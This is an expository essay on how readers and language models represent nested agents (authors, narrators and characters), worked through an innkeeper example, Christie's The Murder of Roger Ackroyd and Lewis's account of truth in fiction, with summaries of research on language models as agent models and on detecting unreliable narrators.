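# Authors, narrators and fictional characters as nested agents in explanations of text

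## Why explaining a story requires representing people who do not exist

A nested agent is an agent that appears inside something another agent has produced. Sherlock Holmes is an example. Arthur Conan Doyle invented Dr Watson, and Watson tells the reader about Holmes. To follow the story, a reader has to keep track of Holmes's beliefs and goals, even though Holmes does not exist and Doyle chose his goals. Literary theorists have worked on these layers of author, narrator and character since the 1920s. Philosophers ask in what sense a sentence about a fictional person can be true, and psychologists study what readers come to believe from stories. AI researchers came to the subject later, through language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text from a vast stock of writing, much of it about invented people.

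### Two reasons for one line

Suppose an innkeeper in a short story tells a traveller, "There are no more trains tonight," although an earlier page mentioned a train at eleven and the innkeeper knows about it. Why is the line there?

The innkeeper lies because he wants the traveller to take a room, and she will take one only if she thinks she cannot leave. The writer has him lie because the plot includes a burglary at midnight, and the traveller needs to be in the house to witness it. Both explanations are correct, although only the writer's goal exists outside the story. The innkeeper doesn't know about the burglary, so a reader who gave it as his reason for lying would have misunderstood the story.

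Literary theorists have separate words for a character's reasons and an author's. Schmid (2020), in *Narrative Motivierung*, uses the German *Motivation* for the reasons behind characters' actions and *Motivierung* for the author's effort to make the work coherent, plausible and effective. Sternberg's *Mimesis and motivation* (2012) starts from the question "Why Is the Discourse Like That?" and treats giving reasons as twofold.

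The writer's goal is more basic than the innkeeper's, since it also explains why the innkeeper has his. He is greedy because the writer needs somebody to detain the traveller. Older storytellers often gave characters no such motive. Haferland's *‚Motivation von hinten‘* uses the German scholar Clemens Lugowski's term "motivation from behind" for events that occur because the ending requires them. Such motivation is common in pre-modern fiction, while modern writers tend to play it down and supply causes within the story.

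A reader needs both answers. Knowing only the writer's goal, a reader can predict that the traveller will stay, but has little idea what the innkeeper will do if she asks for a cab. The innkeeper's goal doesn't explain the storm that washes out the road the same evening, which nobody in the story wanted. Within the story, the weather caused the storm, but the writer made it strike on the night of the lie and the burglary.

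### The levels

The layers between the writer and the traveller can be set out as a list, from the outside in:

1. The *author* is the actual person or system that produced the text, with purposes in the actual world.
2. The *implied author* is the author as a reader reconstructs him or her from the text alone.
3. The *narrator* is whoever tells the story from within the fiction, and may be mistaken or lying.
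4. A *character* is an agent in the story, with beliefs and goals that hold only there.
5. Further agents appear in what a character tells, plans, dreams or supposes.

A story's *storyworld* is the set of things that are true in that story. The last train at eleven and the innkeeper's greed are both part of it.

Theorists broadly agree on what an author is but disagree about the implied author. *Author*, in the living handbook of narratology (the theory of narrative), defines the author, in the narrow sense, as the intellectual creator of a text written for communicative purposes. The American critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "implied author" in 1961, arguing that readers inevitably form a picture of the writer from the way a text is written, however impersonal the writer tries to be. Critics reply that this picture is the reader's own construct, that nobody should treat it as a person,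 and that Booth and his followers never showed how to identify the implied author of a particular text. The same handbook's *Implied Author* (2013) accepts these objections but keeps the concept, partly because the picture can differ from the person. Late in life, Tolstoy was much less convinced of many of his ideas than a reader of his late works would suppose. Dostoevsky's novels showed a remarkable understanding of ideologies that he attacked in his journalism. It seems safest to treat the implied author as a fallible estimate of the author, with no actions of its own.

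*Narrator* (Margolin, 2012) describes one account in which the narrator is a fictional agent who belongs to the storyworld and reports events that are actual for him. His reports can contain errors of fact, interpretation or value judgment. When a narrator hides a murder, as in Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the reader has to reason about several levels at once. But a narrator can be unreliable only if he is reporting events. If he presents himself as making up a tale, there are no facts for him to get wrong.

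The fifth level can contain further levels indefinitely. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, Scheherazade tells of Jaafar, who tells of a tailor, who tells a tale of his own. *Narrative Levels* (2014), in the living handbook of narratology, compares this pattern to Russian dolls. The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan also counts characters' plans, dreams and beliefs about one another's thoughts as embedded narratives, even when no character tells them. The innkeeper's plan contains a traveller who believes that the last train has gone. If the real traveller at his desk has read the timetable, she differs from the one he imagines.

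The story of the innkeeper never mentions his motive, so a reader who kept strictly to the words could not say why he lied. According to the living handbook of narratology's *Character*, readers who recognise a figure as a character understand it through the framework they have applied to people since early childhood, in which a visible outside hides an inside where intentions and wishes arise. Some critics have denied that characters are anything like people. René Wellek and Austin Warren held in 1949 that a character consists only of the words that describe him or that the author has him speak, and L. C. Knights had already mocked the habit of treating characters as people by asking how many children Lady Macbeth had. These critics had a point, because a real woman has a definite number of children whether or not anyone records it, whereas a character has gaps wherever the text neither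 states nor implies an answer. The Encyclopedia of Ludic Terms' *game character* reports that scholars now agree that characters are both pieces of writing and human-like entities. The two answers about the trains fit that view, since one treats the innkeeper as a human-like figure with his own reasons and the other treats him as a piece of writing whose author had different reasons.

### Novels, games and hypotheticals

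Fiction is one of several practices in which people stipulate agents for a purpose. *The principle of minimal departure* (Ryan, 1980) compares some of these practices. Its examples include the remark "If I had been Richard Nixon, I would have burned the tapes"; a father who tells his child that he is a fuzzy green monster and is going to eat the child; and Socrates, in one of Plato's dialogues, saying he is convinced that the soul is immortal.

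In each example, a real person introduces an agent and gives it a situation and a goal, for reasons the agent does not share. The father makes the monster want a meal because he wants to amuse his child. The examples differ in who sets the goals and whether they can change.

In a finished novel, the author has already fixed the characters' goals. A character may change her mind in the tenth chapter, but she does so for every reader. Role-play is looser because the participants can change a character as they go. If a father is playing a hungry monster and his child starts to cry, he can make the monster a vegetarian in the middle of a sentence, and the child can demand the hungry one back. Only the father's own goal, a happy child, explains both versions of the monster. A hypothetical is stricter than either a novel or role-play, because the imagined person's goals must stay the same throughout.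 Suppose a speaker imagines someone with the speaker's own judgment in Nixon's position and draws a conclusion about burning the tapes. If the imagined president came to want the tapes made public halfway through, that conclusion would no longer follow.

Plato's Socrates shows that an invented agent can have a real person's name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* (2018) describes fictional characters as individuals who first appear in a work of fiction. Socrates does not fit this description, since he lived in Athens before Plato wrote about him, but Plato chose the words that Socrates speaks in the dialogues. The line about the soul that Plato gives him therefore does not by itself establish what the historical Socrates believed, or what Plato believed.

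### Why goals come into it

Two terms from statistics and AI help describe what a reader does. A *world model* is a representation of what exists and how it works, used to explain data and answer questions. Most adults' world models include railways, innkeepers, novels and novelists. A *latent variable* is something we don't observe directly but infer because it explains what we do observe. For the reader, the innkeeper's motive and the writer's plan are both latent variables.

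The *posterior* of a hypothesis is its probability after taking the evidence into account. Suppose a reader thinks the innkeeper is equally likely to have lied out of greed or out of kindness (the road is dangerous at night). The innkeeper then charges the traveller double. If a greedy innkeeper would do that 60% of the time and a kind one 10% of the time, the posterior for greed is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The figures are made up, and readers do not usually calculate, but they do suspect greed more after the double charge because a greedy innkeeper is more likely to do that.

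Why should the latent variable be a goal, and not simply a record of what the innkeeper did? The main reason is brevity. Say that he lies about the train, takes the timetable off the wall, sends the porter home and declares the telephone out of order. A list of these actions has four entries and gives no hint of a fifth. The single statement that he wants her to stay, together with what the reader already knows about how people get what they want, accounts for all four and suggests what he will do about the cab. Writing L for the length of a description, the goal earns its place when

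L(goal) + L(actions given the goal) < L(actions).

The second term is not zero, because the goal leaves open whether he hides the timetable or burns it. The sum leaves out general knowledge about people, because the reader also needs it for every other story and for daily life, so very little of its length counts toward this one. The saving also depends on having several actions to explain, since a goal may be no shorter than a single lie. Brevity does not always single out one goal. Loneliness would explain the four actions about as well as greed does, and the reader has little reason to choose between them until the character doubles the price.

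The same reasoning applies one level up, to the writer. The writer needs the traveller in the house at midnight. This explains the lie, the timetable and the storm together, while no fact about the innkeeper explains all three.

### What a language model infers

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes infers approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents the text mentions. It also claims that these representations influence what the model writes next, as a person's intentions influence what the person says. The paper was an early and limited statement of this view. Critics have often concluded the opposite, that a model cannot capture any of the purposes behind the text because it has only text to learn from.

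Andreas's own toy experiment uses an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes only what that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without any information about who wrote each one.

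The articles that the trained network produced were mostly coherent in the way a single author's would be. Of these, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B, and the remaining 36% only with type O. A simple linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for type A articles, it produced type A propositions 89% of the time. The author's type is a latent variable in the sense above. It appears nowhere in the training text, and a network that tracks it predicts the text better. The network as a whole, though, is not any type of author, and it has no settled belief about the propositions until an article is under way.

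For larger models, Andreas relied on other people's results. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. By fixing that unit's value high or low, they could make the network write positive or negative reviews. Stephanie Lin and colleagues had tested models on questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the share rose to 58%, and with a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. The researchers invented Professor Smith to get better answers, so he is a nested agent with a practical use.

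This evidence supports the claim about authors better than the claim about the other agents in a text. The encyclopedia has no characters, and neither do most product reviews. For characters, Andreas mainly offers short samples. In one, Syd eats Lou's lunch, and OpenAI's GPT-3 continues the story by having Syd refill the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou will not notice. Other samples fail badly, such as one in which a person who never ate grilled cheese before her mother died also recalls that her mother always made it for her. Andreas describes the findings as narrow slices, and the models tested are now several generations old.

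In Andreas's account of where text comes from, an agent has beliefs and desires, forms an intention from them, and produces an utterance to carry it out. A story needs a second chain of the same kind inside the first, though Andreas does not spell out this step. The writer produces a text from one set of beliefs and desires, and in that text an innkeeper with quite different ones says that there are no more trains. Representing both chains would help a system predict the innkeeper's line.

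An explanation of a story also has to keep fictional people separate from real ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is at best true in a work of fiction that Holmes was a brilliant detective, while it seems true outright that many readers pity Anna Karenina. A reader who confuses the two kinds of statement may form false beliefs about the real world. How do people and machines keep actual and fictional agents separate, and when do they fail?

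A dull author can say that a character is a genius, but writing out the genius's plan in detail requires someone to think of it. If a very capable AI system works out what a brilliant and malicious character would do, the system then contains a real plan, even though the character is fictional. Is the plan dangerous in itself, or only if something outside the story acts on it?

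## A narrator who hides a murder: inference in The Murder of Roger Ackroyd

The narrator of Agatha Christie's 1926 detective novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* is a village doctor, James Sheppard. After someone stabs his friend Roger Ackroyd in the study of a country house, Sheppard helps a retired detective, Hercule Poirot, look for the killer. Near the end, Poirot works out that Sheppard did it. The innkeeper in the earlier example lied only to another character, but Sheppard also deceives the reader, using very few false statements.

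Sheppard killed Ackroyd because he feared exposure. Mrs Ferrars had poisoned her husband, and Sheppard, who had attended the dying man, was blackmailing her. Before killing herself, she posted a letter to Ackroyd, her fiancé, promising to name the blackmailer. Sheppard was in Ackroyd's study when the letter arrived. He had brought a dictaphone set to play a recording of Ackroyd's voice at half past nine, when Sheppard would be at home.

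### The missing minutes

In Standard Ebooks' *Dinner at Fernly*, the fourth chapter, the butler brings in the post while Ackroyd and Sheppard are talking. Ackroyd opens a letter, reads the beginning aloud, stops before the name and decides to finish it alone. Sheppard urges him to read on, but he refuses. Sheppard reports that the letter "had been brought in at twenty minutes to nine" and was "still unread" when he left Ackroyd at ten minutes to nine. Sheppard pauses at the door, wonders whether he has left anything undone, can think of nothing, and goes.

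Most first-time readers will assume that the argument over the letter filled the ten minutes. The scene takes about three minutes to read aloud, and Sheppard killed Ackroyd in the remaining time. Each of his statements is still correct. The letter was unread because Ackroyd was dead, and Sheppard had left nothing undone because the dictaphone was in place and an armchair hid it from the door.

In the last chapter (also on Project Gutenberg), Sheppard quotes the passage with some pride. "All true, you see," he says, and asks whether a row of stars after the first sentence would have made anyone wonder about the "blank ten minutes". He slightly misquotes himself, turning the single letter into several, and stops just before the sentence saying he could think of nothing.

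Poirot catches Sheppard by working out what he did in the ten minutes after the murder. Sheppard left the house at 8.50 and passed the lodge gates as the church clock struck nine, although everyone agrees that the walk takes five minutes. Poirot concludes that Sheppard ran to the summer-house, put on shoes belonging to Ackroyd's stepson, Ralph Paton, left muddy prints on the study window ledge, climbed in, locked the door from the inside, changed his shoes again and ran to the gate. Poirot repeated these actions himself, and they took exactly ten minutes. As narrator, Sheppard leaves out the murder, which he committed between 8.40 and 8.50, but openly gives the times that expose the cover-up.

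Other sentences change their meaning once the reader knows that Sheppard is the murderer. When Ackroyd mentions the blackmailer, Sheppard pictures Ralph Paton and Mrs Ferrars with their heads together and feels "a momentary throb of anxiety". At first he seems to fear that Ralph is the blackmailer, but the last chapter shows he feared that Mrs Ferrars had been confiding in Ralph. His boast of truthfulness fits less well with his claim that he kept urging Ackroyd to read the letter for a reason "obscure to myself", since he later admits he may have known all along that urging a stubborn man was the best way to stop him.

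### From the author to the text

Four variables are enough to describe how these sentences came about. A is the author's purposes and knowledge. S is the storyworld, including who killed Ackroyd and what each character wants. N is the narrator's purposes in telling the story, and T is the text.

1. The actual world shapes A. Christie lived in a country with dictaphones, village doctors and a public that bought detective novels, and she wanted to give that public a puzzle.
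2. A shapes S. She needs a culprit whom readers will overlook, so she gives the helpful doctor a secret and a reason to kill.
3. S and A shape N. Sheppard began his manuscript hoping to publish it as the history of one of Poirot's failures, so he wants to be accurate about everything except his own crime. Christie, for her part, needs a narrator who will hide the crime without simply lying about it.
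4. All three shape T.

In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

P(A, S, N, T) = P(A) × P(S | A) × P(N | S, A) × P(T | N, S, A)

This equation alone assumes nothing, since the rules of probability let us factor the joint probability of any four variables this way, in any order. This order is useful because it follows the order in which one thing influenced the next, so a reader may have an opinion about each factor. For example, a reader of mysteries has some idea how often authors make the narrator the killer. Few people have a ready opinion about the factors that the reverse order requires, such as the probability of a whole plot given the printed words.

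The reader sees only T and has to work backwards. To judge who killed Ackroyd, she would ideally add up the product over every author and every set of narrator's purposes that she considers possible:

P(S | T) ∝ Σ P(A) × P(S | A) × P(N | S, A) × P(T | N, S, A), summed over A and N.

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". In practice, a reader considers only one or two kinds of author and asks what each would do.

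### How much one vague sentence proves

Suppose a reader gives the narrator a 0.05 probability of being the killer before she reaches the passage about the letter. She thinks that a guilty narrator would write so vague a sentence about those ten minutes with probability 0.3, and an innocent one with probability 0.02, because an innocent man has no reason to skip over what happened. All these numbers are invented. The posterior is

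(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.015 / 0.034 ≈ 0.44.

A single sentence has raised the probability that the doctor is the murderer from one in twenty to nearly one in two. The calculation assumes that the reader notices the vagueness, which Christie took care to prevent. Each step also depends on what kind of author the reader has in mind, as the following figures, also invented, illustrate.

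| What the reader assumes | Prior | Vague if guilty | Vague if innocent | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mystery writer | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| A fair author, who must leave clues | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| A fair author, who also leaves false clues | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| A careless author, who is often vague | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| An author who thinks guilty narrators unfair | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
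| A real memoir | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Fair play is the convention that a detective story must give its readers a real chance of solving the mystery. If the narrator is guilty, an author who follows the convention must leave some such gap, which makes a gap more probable given guilt. The convention also permits her to mislead, so she may give an innocent narrator a suspicious gap too, and then the posterior probability of guilt is lower than it would be for an ordinary writer. A reader who thinks that fair play rules out a guilty narrator will hardly suspect Sheppard even after noticing the sentence.

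The same words would prove much less in a real doctor's memoir. Honest people leave out ten minutes all the time, and a guilty memoirist has no duty to leave clues. He could write that the two men talked about the weather. The author and the narrator would also be the same man, and he would not have invented the events he describes. But a suspicious reader of the memoir could look up the inquest or question the butler, while a reader of the novel has no record of the ten minutes beyond what Christie wrote.

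Poirot is like that suspicious reader. Sheppard's manuscript exists within the story, and Poirot, who has read it, calls it "strictly truthful as far as it went". He cannot ask what Christie would do, so he has to rely on the moved chair, the shoes, the times, and a telegram from a ship's steward who made a telephone call for Sheppard. The novel's readers can use all of this evidence too, and they can also see how few pages remain.

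### Gullible and brilliant readers

Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025) build a mathematical account of fair play in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, using *Ackroyd* as their main example. They imagine several kinds of reader. The gullible reader follows the most prominent clues, as a detective's slower friend would, and comes to suspect Ralph Paton. The brilliant reader works out the correct posterior from the clues inside the story, and infers that the chair was moved to hide a recording machine. The know-it-all reader also knows how authors write stories of this kind. Real people fall somewhere between the gullible reader and the know-it-all.

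Their main result concerns surprise and coherence. It measures a reader's distance from the truth in units of information. With four equally likely suspects, a reader who knows nothing is 2 bits away, meaning that two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would settle the matter. Let C be the amount by which the clues so far have brought the brilliant reader closer to the truth, and let G be the amount by which another reader lags behind the brilliant one. The other reader has then come closer by C − G. If G is larger than C, this is negative, and she is worse off than if she knew nothing. Call the excess D, for deception. It follows that D can be no larger than G − C, or

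D + C ≤ G.

If the clues give the brilliant reader 1.5 bits of information and leave the gullible reader half a bit worse off than with no clues, the gap between them, G, must be at least 2 bits. For anyone who reads as well as the brilliant reader, G is zero, so if the clues are good, that person cannot be misled. Yet people enjoy both the shock and the sense that they should have seen it coming. Wagner and colleagues explain this by proposing that readers follow the story in one way before the solution and reinterpret the clues in another way afterwards.

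They also tried to measure the effect, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the gullible reader and instructing it to treat the events as real and ignore the possibility of misdirection. Twenty people also read stories, choosing among four suspects after each paragraph. On average, the gullible reader was wrong for 64% of the story across ten Poirot stories and 34% across nine Sherlock Holmes stories. The human readers were right more often on Holmes (75%) than on Poirot (66%), but they beat the gullible reader by about 33 percentage points on Poirot, compared with about 7 on Holmes. The comparison supports Christie's reputation for misdirection, but it is imprecise because only eleven of the stories had human readers.

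Language models struggled to write such stories. The clues gave the best-informed reader too little advantage over the gullible one in six of ten stories by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and four of ten by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but the newer models tested did not reliably do better on fairness.

The method assumes that the culprit belongs to a set of suspects whom the reader knows from early on, and the human participants even had a list of them. This assumption matters a great deal in *Ackroyd*, because much of Christie's trick is to keep the reader from considering Sheppard, the narrator, as a suspect. A reader who never considers him has given him a prior of zero, and no clue can raise it, because Bayes's rule only multiplies the prior. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover culprits whom nobody initially considers.

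### What a novel can show about the world

None of this tells a reader anything about real murders. To see why, add a variable W for the actual world:

P(W, A, S, N, T) = P(W) × P(A | W) × P(S | A) × P(N | S, A) × P(T | N, S, A)

Unlike the earlier equation, this one makes an assumption. W appears in the first two factors and nowhere else, so the world can affect the text only by affecting the author. It follows that

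P(W | T) = Σ P(W | A) × P(A | T), summed over A.

The text changes what a reader believes about the author, and through that, what the reader believes about the world. The novel is good evidence that people in the 1920s could buy a dictaphone, because Christie wanted her public to accept the crime as possible and she presumably knew what was in the shops. An equally detailed machine in a fantasy by Christie would be weaker evidence that such a machine existed. Sheppard's confession settles who killed Ackroyd in the storyworld, but all it shows about the actual world is that Christie had a reason to write a confession.

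For this to work, A must include the author's knowledge, habits and mistakes as well as her conscious aims. Even then, the equation leaves out other people who handled the text. The change from "letter" to "letters" in Sheppard's quotation may be a mistake Christie intended him to make, her own mistake, or a typesetter's.

### Booth and the unreliable narrator

Booth arrived at the concept of the implied author through his work on narrators whom readers should not trust. He calls a narrator reliable if the narrator speaks or acts according to the norms of the work, which are the implied author's norms, and unreliable otherwise. This definition needs an implied author because without one the narrator has no standard to depart from. Kindt and Müller, in *The "Implied Author"*, argue that proposals to abandon or replace the concept can hardly succeed if they ignore the problems behind it.

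In the notation above, the implied author is a reader's estimate of A from T. Gérard Genette, the French theorist of narrative, similarly defined the implied author as "everything the text lets us know about the author" and warned against treating this idea as another agent in the narrative. According to the living handbook of narratology, each reading produces its own implied author, even when one person reads the same book twice. A first-time reader of *Ackroyd* may spend most of the book imagining the writer of a conventional village mystery, and on a second reading will imagine a writer who checked every sentence for two meanings. Booth later added a "career author", the figure that an author's works have in common. Readers who know several Christie novels already have such a figure in mind, and it affects their priors.

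Booth's definition of an unreliable narrator seems to include Sheppard, since the implied author hardly shares his attitude to murder. But Booth also wrote that he did not have conscious lying in mind. Booth's unreliable narrator is mistaken, or credits himself with qualities that the author denies him. Hiding the murder does not make Sheppard unreliable by this test, because he knows exactly what he is hiding. He does meet the test in the final chapter when, with all the facts out, he still denies any responsibility for the death of Mrs Ferrars, whom he blackmailed until she killed herself. He appears to mean it, and Christie gives the reader good reason to disagree.

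The two faults also require different inferences. To see through the concealment, a reader has to work out what Sheppard wants her to believe. His aims in writing matter much less for seeing through the excuse, where she has to compare his judgment with the implied author's.

### Levels of telling

Genette classified narrators in two ways. A narrator is *intradiegetic* if the telling is part of a story that somebody else tells, and *extradiegetic* if it isn't. A narrator who takes part in the events is *homodiegetic*, and one who doesn't is *heterodiegetic*. Sheppard is extradiegetic because nobody introduces his manuscript, and homodiegetic because he is a character in it.

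In the fourth chapter, Ackroyd becomes an intradiegetic narrator when he tells Sheppard about Mrs Ferrars's confession. In his account, she describes an unnamed man who has been taking her money. That man is Sheppard, so the innermost story is about the outermost narrator. No one has crossed a boundary between worlds, because all three live in the same village. Levels of narration can therefore multiply without adding levels of existence. The novel's only boundary between levels of existence separates Christie from the characters.

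Genette used the word *metalepsis* for cases in which someone crosses from one narrative level to another. In Julio Cortázar's short story "Continuity of Parks", a man is reading a novel when a killer from that novel approaches him from behind. *Ackroyd* comes close when Poirot advises Sheppard to finish his manuscript, which is the book the reader is holding. But the manuscript is an ordinary object in the storyworld, so Poirot can comment on it as he could on a letter. It would be metalepsis if he said that the murderer must confess soon because only one chapter was left.

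Such crossings are consistent with the factorisation, in which influence runs from author to character and never back. Cortázar wrote both the killer and the man in the armchair, so the reader whom the killer threatens is part of S. A character called "the author" who entered the story to argue with its hero would also be part of S, because the actual author would have written their meeting.

### Does every fiction have a narrator?

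Nobody disputes that Sheppard is a narrator, since he writes "I" and other characters know of his manuscript. In *Anna Karenina*, Tolstoy gives Anna's thoughts just before her death, which no one else in the novel could have known. Philosophers and literary theorists disagree about whether that novel also has a fictional narrator.

Kania (2005) rejects the idea that every fiction has such a narrator and mostly criticizes what he considers the best case for it, Jerrold Levinson's "ontological-gap argument". It runs roughly as follows. A story presents its events as things that happened, so somebody must be reporting them as facts. Tolstoy cannot be that person, because he knows that Anna Karenina never existed. The report must therefore come from someone for whom she is real, and that person must be fictional. David Lewis's account of truth in fiction also assumes a teller of this kind.

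Some defenders make a slightly weaker claim. According to *An Asymmetry of Implicit Fictional Narrators in Literature and Film* (Slugan, 2010), George Wilson holds that almost every novel has at least a minimal narrating agency, except those made up entirely of dialogue. Slugan's own argument is based on tense, which locates events relative to the speaker. If that kind of reference cannot cross from the actual world into a fictional one, the speaker has to be inside the fiction.

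Kania accepts that every narrative has a narrator, but he argues that in some central literary cases the narrator is the actual author. The blog essay *Do Narratives Require Narrators?* disputes the gap argument because a fictional narrator is on the same side of the gap as the events, so adding one brings the actual reader no closer to them. *Who Is the Narrator?* denies that a novel without a visible teller needs someone who knows the events, since an author can present them as imagined. On this view, narrators whom a text does represent are characters like any others.

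A hidden narrator also raises awkward questions, such as how he learned what Anna was thinking. Defenders reply that these questions are silly, like asking why everyone in an opera can sing. Bareis (2020), in *The Implied Fictional Narrator*, points out that the concept has been a decisive tool in literary narratology for many years.

We can use the brevity test for goals to decide, case by case, whether an explanation of a text should include a narrator. It should if the narrator accounts for something that the author and the storyworld leave unexplained. Sheppard does, because the gap at 8.40 makes no sense within the story without his wish to avoid the gallows. Tolstoy and his purposes are enough to explain Anna's last thoughts, so we can drop the narrator, N, which leaves P(A) × P(S | A) × P(T | S, A). In many novels, then, we can explain why the words are there without a narrator. This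 does not refute Levinson, whose argument concerns what readers must imagine when they engage with a story.

### Testing language models on unreliable narrators

Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) describe their work in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* as the first attempt to detect unreliable narrators automatically. They collected 817 short first-person texts, 499 of them excerpts from fiction and the rest blog posts, Reddit posts and hotel reviews. Ten people with undergraduate or graduate training in English literature labelled the texts, with at least two labelling each one. Their level of agreement suggests that the categories are usable (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.75).

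The labels cover three signs of unreliability:

- Verbal tics, such as hedging, digressions or admissions of poor memory.
- A conflicting voice, either another character who contradicts the narrator or the narrator's own unreliable past self.
- Resemblance to a stock figure: the naïf, the madman, the rogue or the clown.

The researchers then tested how well six language models chose the labels when given no examples, one example or three. They also tested the four open models after further training on the fiction excerpts. The scores are macro-averaged F1, out of 100, which combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and counts every label equally. Llama-3.3-70B with one example had the best scores for verbal tics (63.9) and stock figures (30.8). Microsoft's Phi-3-medium had the best score for conflicting voices (35.8), after training.

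The drop is partly due to the number of options, since there were two labels for tics, three for conflicting voices and five for stock figures. Even so, 64 is a modest score when there are only two options. o3-mini, the only reasoning model tested, never scored above 45 on verbal tics. On the two harder tasks, Mistral-7B gave more wrong answers than right ones for texts with two or more characters, as one would expect if it had trouble keeping several agents apart. Newer models have since overtaken all six, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

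The test would also miss Sheppard's deliberate deception, because Brei and colleagues follow Booth in leaving out narrators who mislead on purpose. Their longest text has 1,050 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too short to include both the scene in the study and the point more than twenty chapters later where Poirot contradicts him. An excerpt from the study scene contains few hedges, and no one in it disputes Sheppard's account. A model that called him reliable on that evidence would make the mistake Christie wanted her readers to make.

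*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tests whether models detect contradictions, which a reader would need to do to catch Sheppard. It uses pairs of stories that are identical except for one inconsistency. Measurements of the models' internal states, and of how unexpected the words were to the models, distinguished the consistent versions from the inconsistent ones. However, the models appeared to depend more on general knowledge than human readers do. General knowledge would be little help with Sheppard, because taking ten minutes to reach a garden gate is suspicious only to a reader who remembers that the walk takes five minutes in this story.

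## Sherlock Holmes and what is true in a story

Everyone in *Ackroyd* agrees that the walk to the gate takes five minutes, so a reader can check Sheppard's times against the text. But readers also know many things about a story that the text never mentions. Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes has a liver, yet anyone who doubted it would have misunderstood what sort of stories these are. Readers know it by *import*, which means filling in a story with unstated facts about the actual world. Import needs limits, because no famous detective called Holmes ever lived in the actual Baker Street, and importing that fact would contradict the stories.

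The American philosopher David Lewis proposed the best-known rules for import in his 1978 article "Truth in Fiction". He started with the puzzle of why "Holmes lived in Baker Street" sounds true and "Holmes was a short-order cook in Paris" sounds false, although neither sentence describes anyone who ever lived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019), Lewis's answer is that speakers silently drop the prefix "in the Holmes stories". Restoring the prefix also prevents some bad arguments, such as that Holmes lived in Baker Street, the census lists everyone who lived there, and therefore the census lists Holmes. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about the stories and the second is about London.

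### Which station is nearer?

Even with the prefix, we still need to know what makes a sentence true in the stories when Doyle never wrote it. Lewis answered with possible worlds. A possible world is a way things might have been, complete in every detail. A storyteller normally pretends to be telling the truth about matters he knows. Lewis therefore considered the worlds in which somebody tells the same story as known fact, without pretending. For Holmes, these are worlds where a Dr Watson really shared rooms with a detective and wrote down what he saw.

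The telling is included, and not just the events, because of an objection by the philosopher Saul Kripke that a story could come true by accident and still be fiction. If some obscure Victorian had happened to do everything Holmes does, Doyle's stories would still not be about him. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, replied that the pretence covers the source of the story as well as its events. Even if the events came true by accident, it would still be false that the stories came from someone who knew of them.

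The simplest rule counts a claim as true in the stories if it holds in every world where somebody tells the stories as known fact. Lewis rejected this rule because it brings in no facts from outside the text. One of his examples was whether Holmes lived nearer to Paddington station or to Waterloo. On an actual map, Baker Street is roughly a mile from Paddington and at least two from Waterloo. But as far as Lewis knew, Doyle never mentioned the difference, and London has a different layout in some of the worlds that fit his text. The rule therefore leaves open which station was nearer, as well as whether Holmes had a liver.

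Lewis's Analysis 1 gives priority to the worlds most like ours. Let F be the story told as known fact, let φ be the claim in question, and let D be the distance from the actual world to the nearest world of a given kind. Then φ is true in the story, roughly, if

D(F and φ) < D(F and not φ).

D has no units and represents a judgment about which world differs less from ours on balance. Adding Holmes to London requires some changes, but not moving two railway stations, so a world with Holmes and the usual stations is closer to ours than one with Holmes and rearranged stations. So in the stories, Paddington is the nearer of the two to Holmes's home.

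According to TheArticle's *Holmes' sweet home*, Baker Street was much shorter in the 1890s than it is today, and the house that tourists now visit as 221B is on what was then Upper Baker Street. To fit Holmes's house into the London of 1890, a reader therefore has to imagine the street as longer or numbered differently. Analysis 1 does not determine which change is smaller, but with either one the house is still nearer to Paddington.

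### The snake on the bell-rope

Under Analysis 1, every real-world fact that the story doesn't change is also true in the story, including facts nobody knows. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz, then it is true in the Holmes stories that he did. This result is odd but harmless. "The Adventure of the Speckled Band" (1892) is a harder case. In it, Holmes concludes that a doctor killed his stepdaughter by sending a snake through a ventilator and down a dummy bell-rope to her bed. Holmes calls the snake a swamp adder, and many readers think Doyle meant a Russell's viper.

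The zoologist Carl Gans pointed out in 1970 that a Russell's viper is not a constrictor and cannot make the concertina movement needed to climb a rope. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes his conclusion: "Either the snake reached its victim some other way or the case remains open." Under Analysis 1, Gans is right and Holmes bungled the case, because a world where one detective makes one mistake differs less from ours than a world where a whole species has different muscles. The text allows for a mistake, since, as Lewis noted, Doyle never quite says that Holmes was right about the rope.

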